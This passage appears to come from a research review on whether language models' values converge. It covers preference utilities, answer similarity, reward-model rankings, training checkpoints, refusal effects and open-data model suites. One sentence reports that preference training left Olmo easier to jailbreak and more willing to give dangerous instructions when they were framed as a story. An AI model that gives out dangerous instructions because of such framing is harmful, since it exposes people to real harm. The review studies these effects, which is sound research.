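The most prominent finding from this design is that more capable models have more similar preferences. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked 18 open and 5 proprietary models which of two outcomes they would prefer, presenting pairs in both orders. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

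$$p_{ab} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

Here $p_{ab}$ is the probability that the model prefers outcome $a$ to outcome $b$, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the parrot has a mean of 1, the property right has a mean of 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot 84% of the time. Fitting estimates the means and variances from the observed choices. The utilities of all 500 outcomes form a vector, which is one kind of value profile.

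Mazeika and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of models' vectors and found that it was substantially higher among models with higher accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. They also compared each model with the four models closest to it in MMLU accuracy and measured how much their utilities for each outcome varied. This variation fell as accuracy rose, and the pattern held across different classes of model.

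They describe this as convergence with scale and suggest extensive pretraining on overlapping data as the likely cause. They argue by analogy that large models' internal representations of facts tend to converge, so the models' evaluations might too. Their comparison does not test this hypothesis, because it does not measure how much pretraining text any two models share. A test would compare pairs of models that are equally capable but share different amounts of pretraining text.

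### What else could make capable models agree

Small models may have the same preferences as large ones but express them less reliably. Mazeika and colleagues found that less capable models were less decisive and more often had circular preferences, choosing $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$ and $z$ over $x$. Noise lowers measured similarity, so measured similarity would rise with capability even if the underlying preferences were equally alike in models of every size.

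A researcher can check for this by measuring how well each model agrees with a second run of itself. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) did so for a different kind of choice, asking 18 models to rank the sentences of 120 web documents by importance. It then measured how much the top fifth of sentences overlapped between two models, beyond what sentence position and length would predict. The median overlap roughly tripled, from 0.056 for pairs of 2024 models to 0.178 for pairs of 2026 models. But self-agreement also rose, from 0.101 for GPT-4o to 0.272 for the newer GPT-5.4. Dividing the overlap between models by self-agreement gives 0.55 for the older models and 0.65 for the newer ones. This correction is rough because each self-agreement figure comes from one model, but it suggests that much of the rise reflects more consistent models.

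Some of the convergence may come from models understanding the questions better. Most people would agree on how to rank many of the outcomes, and a model that misreads a description will rank it wrongly.

More capable models are usually newer, and their developers have had more time to refine post-training and more strong models to distil from. Nakayashiki and Watanabe found that agreement rose with model size, from 0.041 between two small models to 0.164 between two frontier models. It also rose with release date, and they say their sample cannot separate size from release date. Mazeika and colleagues' ordering by MMLU accuracy has the same limitation, and it would be compatible with shared values coming from pretraining, post-training or distillation.

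**Question format.** Hung's study partly replicates Mazeika and colleagues' work, because one of its five question formats uses their prompt word for word. Averaged over all formats, the preferences of the five models with complete data correlated with one another at 0.62 to 0.95, so capable models from 2026 agree. But what they agreed on depended on the question format. Two of the other formats asked how large a downside a model would accept to keep collecting points. The average ranking from forced choices correlated at 0.01 with one of these and −0.29 with the other, so convergence in forced choices may not extend to other ways of asking.

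Other critics question whether one set of answers can represent a model. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's ranking of countries changes with its deployment context, and ran a smaller version of the utility experiment in several contexts. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) objected that many of the 500 outcomes are abstract or unrealistic, and instead studied models' choices among real tasks.

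Comparing released models can't show which possible causes matter when nearly every model shares them. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models and 500 people questions such as how many hours a parent can leave a 12-year-old home alone. The models' answers were more alike than the people's. Patel and colleagues mention four possible reasons, all of which apply to almost every model in their sample: overlapping web text, a common network architecture, the objective of predicting the next token, and similar alignment procedures.

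### Similar text and the measure N

Much of the debate about whether models are becoming alike concerns the text they write. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers per request from each. They converted every answer into an embedding, a vector that lies close to the vectors of texts with related meanings. For the 25 models they report in detail, the average cosine similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3's answers had an average similarity of 0.82 with those of an Alibaba Qwen model and 0.81 with those of GPT-4o.

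Jiang and colleagues write that the exact causes "remain unclear" because developers keep their training details private. They mention two possible causes, shared data pipelines (overlapping training text) and contamination with synthetic data (a common teacher). The similarity scores are consistent with either.

The similarity scores also look like stronger evidence of convergence than they are. Jiang and colleagues compare them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two answers to the same request share a subject and a format. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured the similarity of answers that respond to one request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a median of 0.70 to 0.72. Some convergence remained after this correction,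 since the original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did. However, people also often compare time to a river, and neither study has a comparable set of human answers to show whether models converge more than people do.

A re-analysis from November 2026 uses a stricter comparison. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, collected at least 30 answers to each of 279 requests from each of 18 models and compared them on 25 measures, including embeddings, wording, length and formatting. For each measure they calculated

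$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{intra}}}$$

$D_{\text{intra}}$ is the average distance between two answers from the same model to the same request, $D_{\text{inter}}$ is the average between answers from different models to the same request, and $D_{\text{random}}$ is the average between answers drawn at random from all models and requests. If $N = 1$, answers from different models to the same request differ no more than answers from the same model. If $N = 0$, they are as far apart as random pairs.

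For embeddings, the distances were 0.895 for random pairs, 0.176 between models and 0.101 within a model, which gives

$$N = \frac{0.895-0.176}{0.895-0.101} = 0.905$$

$N$ was only 0.341 for BLEU, which measures overlap in short word sequences, and 0.115 for how answers open. The models' answers thus have much the same broad content but differ in wording and presentation, and a study that uses only embeddings would miss most of the differences.

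Whether models appear to converge over time also depends on the measure. Qiu and colleagues compared releases from five model families in 2024 and 2026. The average embedding distance between models fell by 10.0%, but a comparison of individual sentences showed a rise of 9.6%. The distance between models changed significantly on 21 measures, and it increased on 14 of them. Individual models repeated themselves more on 17 of the 22 measures with a significant change. The significance tests resampled the requests but not the models, so they don't show whether another five families would have changed in the same way.

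$N$ can mislead a researcher who tracks it over time. If the embedding distance within each model fell from 0.101 to 0.050 and nothing else changed, $N$ would drop from 0.905 to 0.851, even though the models were no further apart. Qiu and colleagues therefore use the raw distances to study trends and $N$ to rank measures.

None of these results measures values. Two answers about a promotion can use almost the same words but recommend opposite choices, or share little wording and both put family first. But the logic of $N$ also applies to value profiles. A researcher can compare the distance between two models' profiles with the distance between repeated profiles of one model, and use profiles with shuffled questions as the random reference.

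Zhang and colleagues compared values directly, using scenarios that force a choice between two legitimate values. They found that models from the same provider expressed more similar values than models from different providers. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no correlation. This evidence can't separate the causes, because models from one provider often have related base models, overlapping post-training data, the same written guidelines and perhaps the same teacher models, and any of these could account for the similarity.

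### Base models and reward-model rankings

Comparing reward models is closer to comparing values than measuring text similarity is. A reward model scores possible answers, and developers use the scores to train chat models by reinforcement learning. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied ten open reward models, four built on versions of Google's Gemma 2 and six on versions of Meta's Llama 3. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then correlated the token rankings for each of the 45 pairs of models and tested whether shared characteristics predicted the correlations.

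In the follow-up study by Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, the choice of base model explained 27% of the variation in how similar two reward models' rankings are. This does not mean that 27% of a reward model's values come from pretraining, and the figure leaves out whatever all ten models have in common.

The figure also depends on the other variables in the regression. In the 2025 study, Christian and colleagues added the developer, the number of parameters and each model's position on RewardBench, a leaderboard for reward models. Leaderboard position then accounted for nearly all of the variation. The best-fitting regression kept only leaderboard position, with a coefficient of 0.69, and base model, with a coefficient of 0.05. The researchers conclude that reward models resemble each other mainly because they fit the same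 external standard, and partly because they share a base model.

That conclusion is hard to draw from ten models, because models with similar leaderboard positions usually share a base and a size. The three highest-ranked models all use the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and the next three all use the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Leaderboard position may also be a result of the base model. If so, holding position constant removes part of the effect under study, and the coefficient of 0.05 may be too low. The 27% may be too high because it includes the effects of other characteristics that go with the base.

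The p-values have the problem described above. Christian and colleagues report p < 0.001 for the base model from a simple regression on pairs. There are only 210 ways to label four of the ten models as Gemma and six as Llama, so a permutation test on these labels could not give a p-value below about 0.005.

This work also uses "base model" loosely, for the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma and Llama that the reward models started from. These had already been through Google's or Meta's post-training, so the 27% mixes the effects of pretraining and earlier post-training. Christian and colleagues addressed this in 2026 by examining word probabilities in the pretrained versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They found the same contrast there, with Gemma favouring words about relationships and Llama favouring words about individual achievement. They also trained their own reward models under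 controlled conditions.

Two reward models from the 2025 study can be compared without regression because the same developer trained both with the same preference data, one from a Gemma model and one from a Llama model. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to forms of "love", and the Llama version to forms of "freedom". The preference data can't explain this difference, but the starting models' pretraining text, size or previous post-training could.

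### Natural experiments among released models

Pairs like this are *natural experiments*, in which developers happened to hold one factor constant while changing another. They are more informative than a regression across many unrelated models because the researcher can identify what differs. Three comparisons among chat models are especially useful.

| Comparison | Held fixed | Not held fixed |
|---|---|---|
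| Tülu 3 and Meta's own Llama 3.1 chat model of the same size | Base model, architecture, tokenizer | Post-training data and methods, teachers, developer |
| Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 | Developer, general sequence of post-training stages | Base model, pretraining text, exact post-training data, release date |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillations into Qwen and Llama | Teacher, source of the training answers | Base model, pretraining text, earlier post-training, often size |

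Tülu 3 and Meta's chat model started from identical weights, so any difference between their value profiles that exceeds the noise floor must come from post-training. A similarity is harder to interpret because it could come from the base or from both teams wanting a helpful and harmless assistant. The researcher therefore needs a third chat model with a different base. If Tülu 3 resembles Meta's model more than it resembles the third model, the shared base may be part of the reason, but Tülu's post-training data could also happen to be closer to Meta's than to the third model's.

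Hung's comparison of Llama 3.1 and Hermes 3 has the same structure, with several outside models. Llama's preferences were far closer to those of DeepSeek (0.60), GLM (0.58) and GPT (0.57) than to those of Hermes, but Hermes's profile is too noisy for this to be strong evidence that post-training had overridden the base. Replacing Hermes with Tülu 3 would be an easy way to improve the comparison if Tülu answers the questions reliably.

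The Allen Institute applied similar post-training recipes to Llama 3.1 and to its own Olmo 3 base. If post-training determines values, the resulting chat models should resemble each other more than either resembles other developers' models. Qiu and colleagues compared text from the two models at matching stages of post-training. The embedding distance between them fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after the final reinforcement learning stage, but the models' headings and opening phrases became less alike.

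The final distance is close to 0.176, the average across the 18 models in Qiu and colleagues' main comparison, where most pairs are of models from different developers. The two figures come from separate analyses, but there is no sign in them that a common recipe made the content of the answers unusually similar. The drop during preference optimization could happen to any two models that go through DPO. Following an unrelated pair through the same stages would test this. Comparing values is further complicated because Olmo 3's base model had already seen instruction data during midtraining, so the two bases differ in more than their web text.

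DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models of several sizes on answers from its reasoning model R1. If distillation transfers values, the Qwen and Llama versions should resemble R1 and each other more than Qwen's and Meta's own chat models do. If values come mainly from the base model, each version should stay close to its original family. However, many of R1's answers concern mathematics and code and carry little information about values, so even if values don't transfer here, they might when a model is distilled on everyday advice. The starting points also differ. The 70-billion-parameter Llama version began from one of Meta's chat models, so it may have kept values from Meta's post-training.

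A measure of lineage suggests that distillation leaves much of the original model in place. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares fingerprints made from lists of tokens near a model's final layers and scores their overlap from 0 to 1. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 scored 0.57 to 0.58 against Qwen2.5 models, compared with an average of 0.22 for unrelated models and 0.81 for Qwen2.5-32B and its own chat version. But a model's values could still shift toward its teacher's while its fingerprint continues to match its family's, so researchers have to measure value profiles directly.

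All three comparisons involve a Llama model. If Llama's pretraining produced values that are unusually persistent or easy to change, that would affect all three results. Each comparison therefore needs to be repeated with another base model before its result can be generalized to language models as a whole.

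## Comparing checkpoints of one model before and after post-training

Comparing finished models can't show when their values became similar. Some developers also release *checkpoints*, which are copies of a model from successive points in its training. A researcher can ask the base model and the checkpoints after SFT, preference optimization and reinforcement learning the same questions about values. These checkpoints all come from one base model, so the architecture, pretraining text and developer stay the same.

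### Following several lineages through the same stages

A single lineage shows when values change, but several lineages are needed to show that models converge. Suppose Olmo 3 rates the justifiability of divorce at 5 as a base model and at 8 after SFT. If a second lineage moves from 7 to 8, SFT has closed a two-point gap. If it moves from 7 to 10, the gap is still two points, even though Olmo 3's scores are the same in both cases.

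The researcher therefore follows at least two lineages and, after each stage $k$, averages the similarity of every pair:

$$S_k = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(a,b)\in P}\operatorname{sim}(v_{a,k},\,v_{b,k})$$

Here $v_{a,k}$ is the value profile of lineage $a$ after stage $k$, and $P$ is the set of pairs. The lineages converge most at the stage with the largest common shift, $S_k - S_{k-1}$. Part of any rise at SFT may come from steadier answers alone, so the researcher should also run each checkpoint twice and check how well the two runs agree.

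Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 are the obvious pair to start with, because the Allen Institute released checkpoints of both after each stage. But the two went through similar post-training, so if their values converge, that similarity may be the reason. A third lineage from another developer would help test this, but suitable ones are harder to find. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) notes that some open models have no public SFT checkpoint.

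The effect of a training stage can also depend on the stages before it. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* applied DPO and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, in both orders to models that had been through SFT. The models exaggerated the majority opinion in their training data least when GRPO came last, and much more when DPO came last. One sequence of checkpoints therefore shows the effect of DPO only at that point in the sequence, and the effect might differ after other training.

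In Olmo 3, SFT for the "Instruct" model starts from the SFT checkpoint of the "Think" model, which had already been trained on about 2.3 million examples of written-out reasoning (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*). A comparison of the base model with the Instruct SFT checkpoint therefore covers two rounds of SFT, although the stage names suggest only one.

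### Getting a base model to answer

The main difficulty is measuring the base model. It may respond to a question about divorce with a second question or a forum thread instead of an answer, and a prompt that does get an answer may also affect the result.

Arav Dhoot had this problem when testing whether Olmo 3 discloses its use of a planted wrong hint. The base model failed to disclose the hint's influence more often than any later checkpoint, almost entirely because of how its output was formatted. In 85% of these failures, it produced very long text, often repeating the question over and over. In another 9% it gave the answer before the reasoning, and in 6% it gave no reasoning. This happened even though Dhoot had presented the task as a page of worked solutions with three examples.

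Researchers use five main methods, and each can add something of its own:

| Method | What the researcher does | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Completion prompt | Writes the start of a sentence for the model to finish | The views of whoever would write such a sentence, and many unusable answers |
| Few-shot prompt | Puts several answered questions before the real one | The opinions, tone and numbers in the examples |
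| Assistant-style prompt | Opens the answer with a phrase such as "Sure! Happy to help" | The model's existing picture of how an assistant talks |
| Token probabilities | Reads the probability of each answer option without generating text | A preference for a letter or position |
| Value-neutral SFT | Trains the base model briefly on examples unrelated to values | Any side effects of that training |

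**Completion prompts** influence the model's answers least, but those answers are the hardest to score. "Divorce is" could begin a sermon or a law textbook, and a base model reproduces a mixture of such sources. The average over many completions describes that mixture, which may not correspond to any consistent set of priorities.

**Few-shot prompts** give tidier answers but can also change what the answers say. Fortier and colleagues asked for metaphors about time after showing three examples. With well-known examples, 82% of the answers compared time to a river and 17% to a thief. With less conventional examples, the river's share fell to 27% and the thief's to 2%, and the rest used 26 other images. None of the images in the examples became a common answer, so a researcher who checked only for copying would have missed the effect. In a values study, three examples with permissive answers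 could make a base model look permissive. Using several sets of examples on unrelated subjects would reduce this risk.

Studies often give few-shot examples only to the models that need them. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) added three worked examples for models without instruction tuning. Any difference between the base and chat models then includes the effect of the examples.

**Assistant-style prompts** come closest to the way people question chat models, but they also encourage a base model to imitate any chatbot output in its pretraining text. If two base models agree only under such a prompt, they may share a stereotype of AI assistants that post-training later builds on.

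**Token probabilities** avoid generated text altogether. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) notes that the method works for models that can't follow instructions, and Christian and colleagues used word probabilities to compare the base versions of Llama and Gemma. The researcher usually asks a multiple-choice question and reads the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, show the options in both orders and average the results:

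$$s_x = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[p(\text{A}\mid x\text{ is option A}) + p(\text{B}\mid x\text{ is option B})\Big]$$

Suppose a base model gives "A" a probability of 0.8 when option A is to put family first, and gives "B" 0.3 when that is option B. The average across the two orders is 0.55, so the model mostly preferred the letter A. Testing only the first order would have suggested a strong preference for family.

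This method can mislead with chat models, which may begin with "My answer is" or a refusal instead of "A" or "B". If the researcher rescales the probabilities of "A" and "B" to add up to 1, a model that is 99% likely to refuse still appears to have a preference. Reporting the total probability of "A" and "B" before rescaling would reveal this.

**Value-neutral SFT** replaces the prompt with training. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* took 50,000 examples from Tülu 3's SFT data and had another model flag those relevant to at least one of 66 values. It then fine-tuned several base models on 19,748 of the unflagged examples. The resulting models can answer normal questions, so they are a useful baseline for later checkpoints. But they have still learned an assistant's manner, and a filter that checks examples one at a time could miss values that show only across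 many of them.

No method is neutral, so a researcher should use at least two and check whether they agree. Chat models can also complete text, so a researcher can give them the same prompt as the base model. Suppose a base model gives divorce a score of 5 with a completion prompt. Its chat version gives a 6 with the same prompt and an 8 in the normal chat format. Of the three-point change, one point appears with the prompt held fixed and two appear only when the format changes. Those two points may reflect values that the model learned in post-training and expresses only as an assistant, so they are not necessarily an error. Reporting all three scores lets readers see how much of the change depends on the format.

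### Similarity after each stage in Olmo 3 and Tülu 3

Fortier and colleagues used checkpoints to study when a model's answers to open-ended requests become repetitive. They took Olmo 3 at 7 and 32 billion parameters and Tülu 3 at 8 and 70 billion, and gave each checkpoint 100 requests that have many good answers, such as naming songs for a rainy night. They collected 50 answers to each request and measured the average cosine similarity between the answers' embeddings:

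| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Similarity was already high after SFT, and Fortier and colleagues describe the later increases as modest. The requests that produced the most uniform answers after one stage were largely the same after the next, with rank correlations of 0.870 to 0.994.

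"Modest" describes the change in Olmo better than the change in Tülu. DPO reduced the average distance between answers (1 minus the similarity) by about 14% in the Olmo models and by about a third in the Tülu models. After SFT, Tülu 8B's similarity score was close to the 0.70–0.72 that Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers expressing *different* ideas in response to one request. If the two studies' scores are comparable, much of Tülu's repetitiveness appeared during DPO.

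These scores compare one model's answers with each other, so they don't measure convergence between models. Two models can each repeat themselves and still disagree. For example, with an assistant-style prompt, the Llama 3.1 8B base model compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while the Olmo 3 7B base model compared it to a thief in 85%.

Fortier and colleagues also left base models out of the stage comparison because they thought the special prompts base models need would make it unfair. They tested base models separately, asking Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B for 100 metaphors on each of five topics. A plain completion prompt gave varied answers. Few-shot prompts made the answers more alike, and the assistant-style prompt gave the most uniform answers in all three models. Qwen3 needed the least guidance, possibly because its pretraining data included more text resembling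 instructions and answers.

With the assistant-style prompt, all three base models most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. This is direct evidence that the lineages agreed before post-training. The models disagreed about nostalgia, which Llama most often compared to a time machine, Olmo to a blanket and Qwen to a ghost. The prompt may have encouraged some of the agreement, but it was the same for all three models, so it can't explain why they agreed on some topics and not on others.

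### Whether SFT reveals or introduces a preference

Fortier and colleagues claim that SFT reveals and amplifies preferences from pretraining but can't introduce new ones. To test this, they changed the SFT data for the Llama 3.1 8B base model. They began with 950 general examples from LIMA, a small SFT dataset that contains no requests for metaphors, and added 30 metaphors to teach the format. None of the 30 used the five test topics or the images under study. After this training, the model still had a favourite image for four of the five topics, so it must have learned those associations before SFT.

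They then added one metaphor for each test topic and trained a new model for each of four conditions. When the added metaphor used the image that was already most common, that image appeared in 48–92% of the outputs. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in 1–12%. When it used an implausible one, such as time as a sandwich, the model did not adopt it. Adjusting all the model's weights instead of a small set of added ones gave the same result, with the implausible images appearing in 0% of outputs.

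But a further test undermines the strong version of the claim. Fortier and colleagues repeated the sandwich metaphor in the training data, and the model learned it after five to seven copies, which were less than 1% of the examples. The same share of the roughly 2.2 million examples in Olmo 3's Instruct SFT data would be more than 10,000 examples. A teacher model that wrote much of such a dataset could easily express a favourite opinion that often. The result supports the narrower conclusion that SFT needs more examples to teach a preference the base model lacks than to strengthen one it has.

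Fortier and colleagues reply that looking for even one copy is a generous test, because models converge on many answers that never appear in their post-training data. This is a good reason to think that some shared answers don't come from SFT data, but SFT may still introduce others.

The implausible metaphors also had an effect, although the model didn't copy them. When all the weights were trained, adding "nostalgia is a cupcake" reduced the share of the favourite image, a photograph, from 79% to 32%. SFT also changed the favourites. The Llama base model's were a time machine for nostalgia, a bridge for language and a light for hope, but after SFT with the 30 format examples they were a photograph, a map and a compass. If the base model had several latent preferences, the SFT data helped determine which ones users would see.

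**Loss of diversity varies with training data.** Karouzos and colleagues compared the Olmo 3 7B base model with three lines of training that start from it. They generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think line was trained on the reasoning of two teacher models, the Instruct line on data from a wider range of sources, and the RL-Zero line skipped SFT and DPO.

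By the end of SFT, the Think line had lost 62% of the base model's diversity and the Instruct line 38%. DPO then removed another 4 percentage points from Think and 23 from Instruct. The choice of SFT data made more difference than it should have if SFT only revealed a fixed tendency in the base model. But the two lines finished at similar levels, keeping 38% and 34% of the original diversity, so the data affected the timing of the loss more than its final size.

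RL-Zero kept 93% of its diversity, which suggests that training itself doesn't make answers uniform. But the RL-Zero models follow instructions much less well, and they may not have become enough like assistants for a latent preference to show. On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested subjects, the Think line lost 78% of its diversity. Karouzos and colleagues measured how similar the texts were, so they could not tell which viewpoints had disappeared.

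**Metaphors are not values.** A sandwich is an unusual image for time, while both sides of most value questions are common in web text. The difference matters because training starts from the base model's probabilities. Dierking and colleagues give the standard formula for the ideal result of reward-based training, from which it follows that

$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_2)}\,e^{\beta(r_1-r_2)}$$

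Here $\pi$ is the probability of an answer after training, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is its probability before, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ is larger when training allows the model to move further from its starting point. If a model chooses family 40% of the time and the promotion 60%, with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ respectively, the two become equally likely when $\beta(r_1-r_2) = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.4$. If it produces a sandwich metaphor 0.1% of the time and a river metaphor 50%, the required value is $\ln 500 \approx 6.2$, about 15 times as large. The formula is for reward-based training, but in the metaphor experiment the results of SFT depended similarly on the starting probabilities.

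This predicts that SFT can change values more easily than it can teach strange metaphors. Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned models towards one side of everyday cultural disagreements, such as individual freedom against loyalty to the group. Early in the first pass through the data, the models already chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, and their defaults shifted even where they had originally leaned the other way. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) also traces changes in stance during post-training, including SFT. So even if the pattern in metaphors comes from pretraining, SFT can be the source of a shared value.

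### When Olmo 3's values change

Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, directly examined the values of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct throughout its training. They used questions in the style of Zhang and colleagues' two-value scenarios. Another language model judged how strongly each answer supported each value, and they used a Bradley-Terry model to rank the values from these judgments.

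Values related to safety, such as giving age-appropriate answers, rose during SFT and fell during DPO. The reinforcement learning stage changed the ranking least, perhaps because it used only verifiable rewards. Comparing only the base and final models would have missed much of this, because the rise and fall partly cancel.

Sun and colleagues also tried to predict the changes caused by DPO from the preference data alone. For each pair of answers, they subtracted the model's activations on the worse answer from its activations on the better one. They then used answers that express each value to find a direction for that value in the same activation space. The dot product of the difference and the direction shows how far a training pair pushes the model towards that value. They averaged these dot products over the dataset and ranked the values by predicted change. The Spearman correlation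 between predicted and actual changes, which compares only rankings, was 0.741.

Sun and colleagues found that most of the change during DPO came from the model refusing fewer requests. They think the method was probably detecting this simpler tendency rather than many specific values learned from the data.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) also found in *Anatomy of Post-Training* that training a model on Olmo 3's preference data made it easier to manipulate with jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's refusals. The Allen Institute (Ai2) reports from the same project that preference training improved Olmo's general abilities but made it more willing to give dangerous instructions when a request presented them as part of a story.

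The study covers a single lineage, so it can't show whether SFT or DPO makes different models' values converge.

### How a change in refusals can look like a change in values

In a test of values, refusing to reproduce a chapter of a copyrighted novel might count as strong support for intellectual property. Refusing to write an explicit story might get the top score for age-appropriateness, and refusing to give details of an assault might get the top score for sensitivity to trauma. If DPO makes the model refuse less, all three scores fall together. The results then appear to show changes in three values when the model has only become less likely to refuse, and its advice about promotions or divorce may be the same as before.

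Refusing is still a choice with moral content, so a fall in refusals is a real change in behaviour, but it is a mistake to count it separately for every value the test links to refusing. The same problem affects comparisons between developers. Among the twelve models in Zhang and colleagues' original test, the Claude models ranked values linked to refusal highly, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 ranked them low. Some of the differences in character between these models may therefore be differences in how often they refuse.

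Refusals can also make models appear to converge. For example, two base models might answer 100 two-option questions and agree on 50. SFT then teaches both to refuse the same 40 questions and doesn't change their other answers. If they still agree on half of the remaining 60, and the researcher counts a shared refusal as agreement, the measured agreement rises from 50% to 70%. Base models seldom refuse, so this effect appears at SFT, the stage where many researchers expect convergence.

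How a study records refusals therefore affects its result. Didenko and colleagues exclude them from the main analysis, then repeat it with each refusal replaced by the most common answer to that question. *Think Again!* (2025) distinguishes refusals from neutral answers by placing opinions on a line from −1 to 1 and refusals off the line at $0.5i$, so that a refusal is equally far from strong agreement and strong disagreement.

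Excluding refusals can bias a comparison because models don't refuse at random. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) tested six AI systems in conversations with users of different political identities. On abortion, Claude answered 35% of the time when users were strongly conservative and almost never otherwise, so an average would mainly reflect its answers to that small group. Timoneda instead reports separately whether a system answers and what position it takes.

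The prompt also affects refusals. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), a study using questions from Swiss referendums, Gemini refused 98% of brief questions in German but 13% when the prompt gave the full context. Using different prompts for the base and chat models could therefore change the refusal rate.

A stage-by-stage study should report the refusal rate at every checkpoint and compare values only on questions that all the checkpoints answer. It can also use questions that give models little reason to refuse. On questions rewritten this way, the changes in Olmo's values still tended to divide between safety-related and other values, though less clearly. Refusals may explain most of DPO's effect on Olmo's scores, but some of it seems to be a broader shift away from caution.

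## Using models whose training data are public

Checkpoints can show at which stage a model's values change, but finding out which text changed them requires the training data. Most developers keep their data private. A few groups publish theirs along with their models, so anyone can search the data for text resembling a model's answers, measure which opinions the data contain, or pretrain new copies of a model on altered data.

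### What each group releases

In 2023, the research group EleutherAI released Pythia, a set of base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The models were all trained on the same documents in the same order, using the Pile, a public corpus of mostly English text. Each model comes with 154 checkpoints. Because the order is public, a researcher can work out which documents came before any checkpoint and test whether the model's answers changed after a particular batch.

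PolyPythias repeats the Pythia training for five small model sizes with nine more random seeds each. DataDecide, from the Allen Institute, contains small models trained on 25 corpora with three seeds per corpus. It comes closest to the pretraining part of the full factorial design.

The Allen Institute's OLMo models are larger and include chat versions. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes the release of OLMo 2 with its weights, all its training data and code, and thousands of intermediate checkpoints. The institute post-trained OLMo 2 with the recipe it had developed for Tülu 3. Only Tülu 3's post-training data are public, because it is built on Llama 3.1, whose pretraining corpus Meta has not released.

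| Suite | Public training data | What differs between models | Chat versions | Comparison it makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | The Pile, in its exact order | Size, checkpoint, duplicates kept or removed | No | When a tendency appears during pretraining |
| PolyPythias | The Pile | Random seed, size up to 410 million parameters | No | The noise floor for pretraining |
| DataDecide | 25 corpora | Corpus, seed, size up to 1 billion parameters | No | The effect of the corpus against the effect of the seed |
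| OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 | Pretraining, midtraining and post-training sets | Size, training stage | Yes | A model's answers against the data from each stage |
| Tülu 3 | Post-training sets only | Size, training stage | Yes | Different post-training on the Llama 3.1 base |

The suites with several corpora or seeds have no chat models, while those with chat models use only one pretraining corpus per generation. A researcher can partly make up for this, without any pretraining, by fine-tuning DataDecide's base models on Tülu 3's post-training data, which would vary the pretraining corpus and hold post-training fixed.

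OLMo 2 can also be used to estimate a noise floor for midtraining. Walsh and colleagues midtrained the 7-billion-parameter model three times, with the data in a different order each time, and averaged the resulting weights. Comparing the value profiles of the three models before averaging would show how much data order affects them.

*Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists matching base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints for OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, and SFT, DPO and final checkpoints for Tülu 3. It also lists base, SFT and DPO checkpoints for Zephyr, a chat model that Hugging Face built on Mistral 7B. A stage-by-stage comparison needs a lineage from another developer, and Zephyr could serve as one, although Mistral's pretraining data are private.

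Pretraining checkpoints can also show how early a tendency forms. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looked for directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits, and found them very early in pretraining. Directions taken from a base checkpoint could steer the fully post-trained versions of the same model. This shows that post-training reuses representations from pretraining. But a model can represent a trait such as honesty without being honest, so how honest it is could still come from post-training.

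### Searching the corpus for text that matches an answer

The Allen Institute's search tool compares an answer with all of a model's training data in a few seconds. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it works:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the data.
2. It keeps the stretches made of the least common words, up to one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
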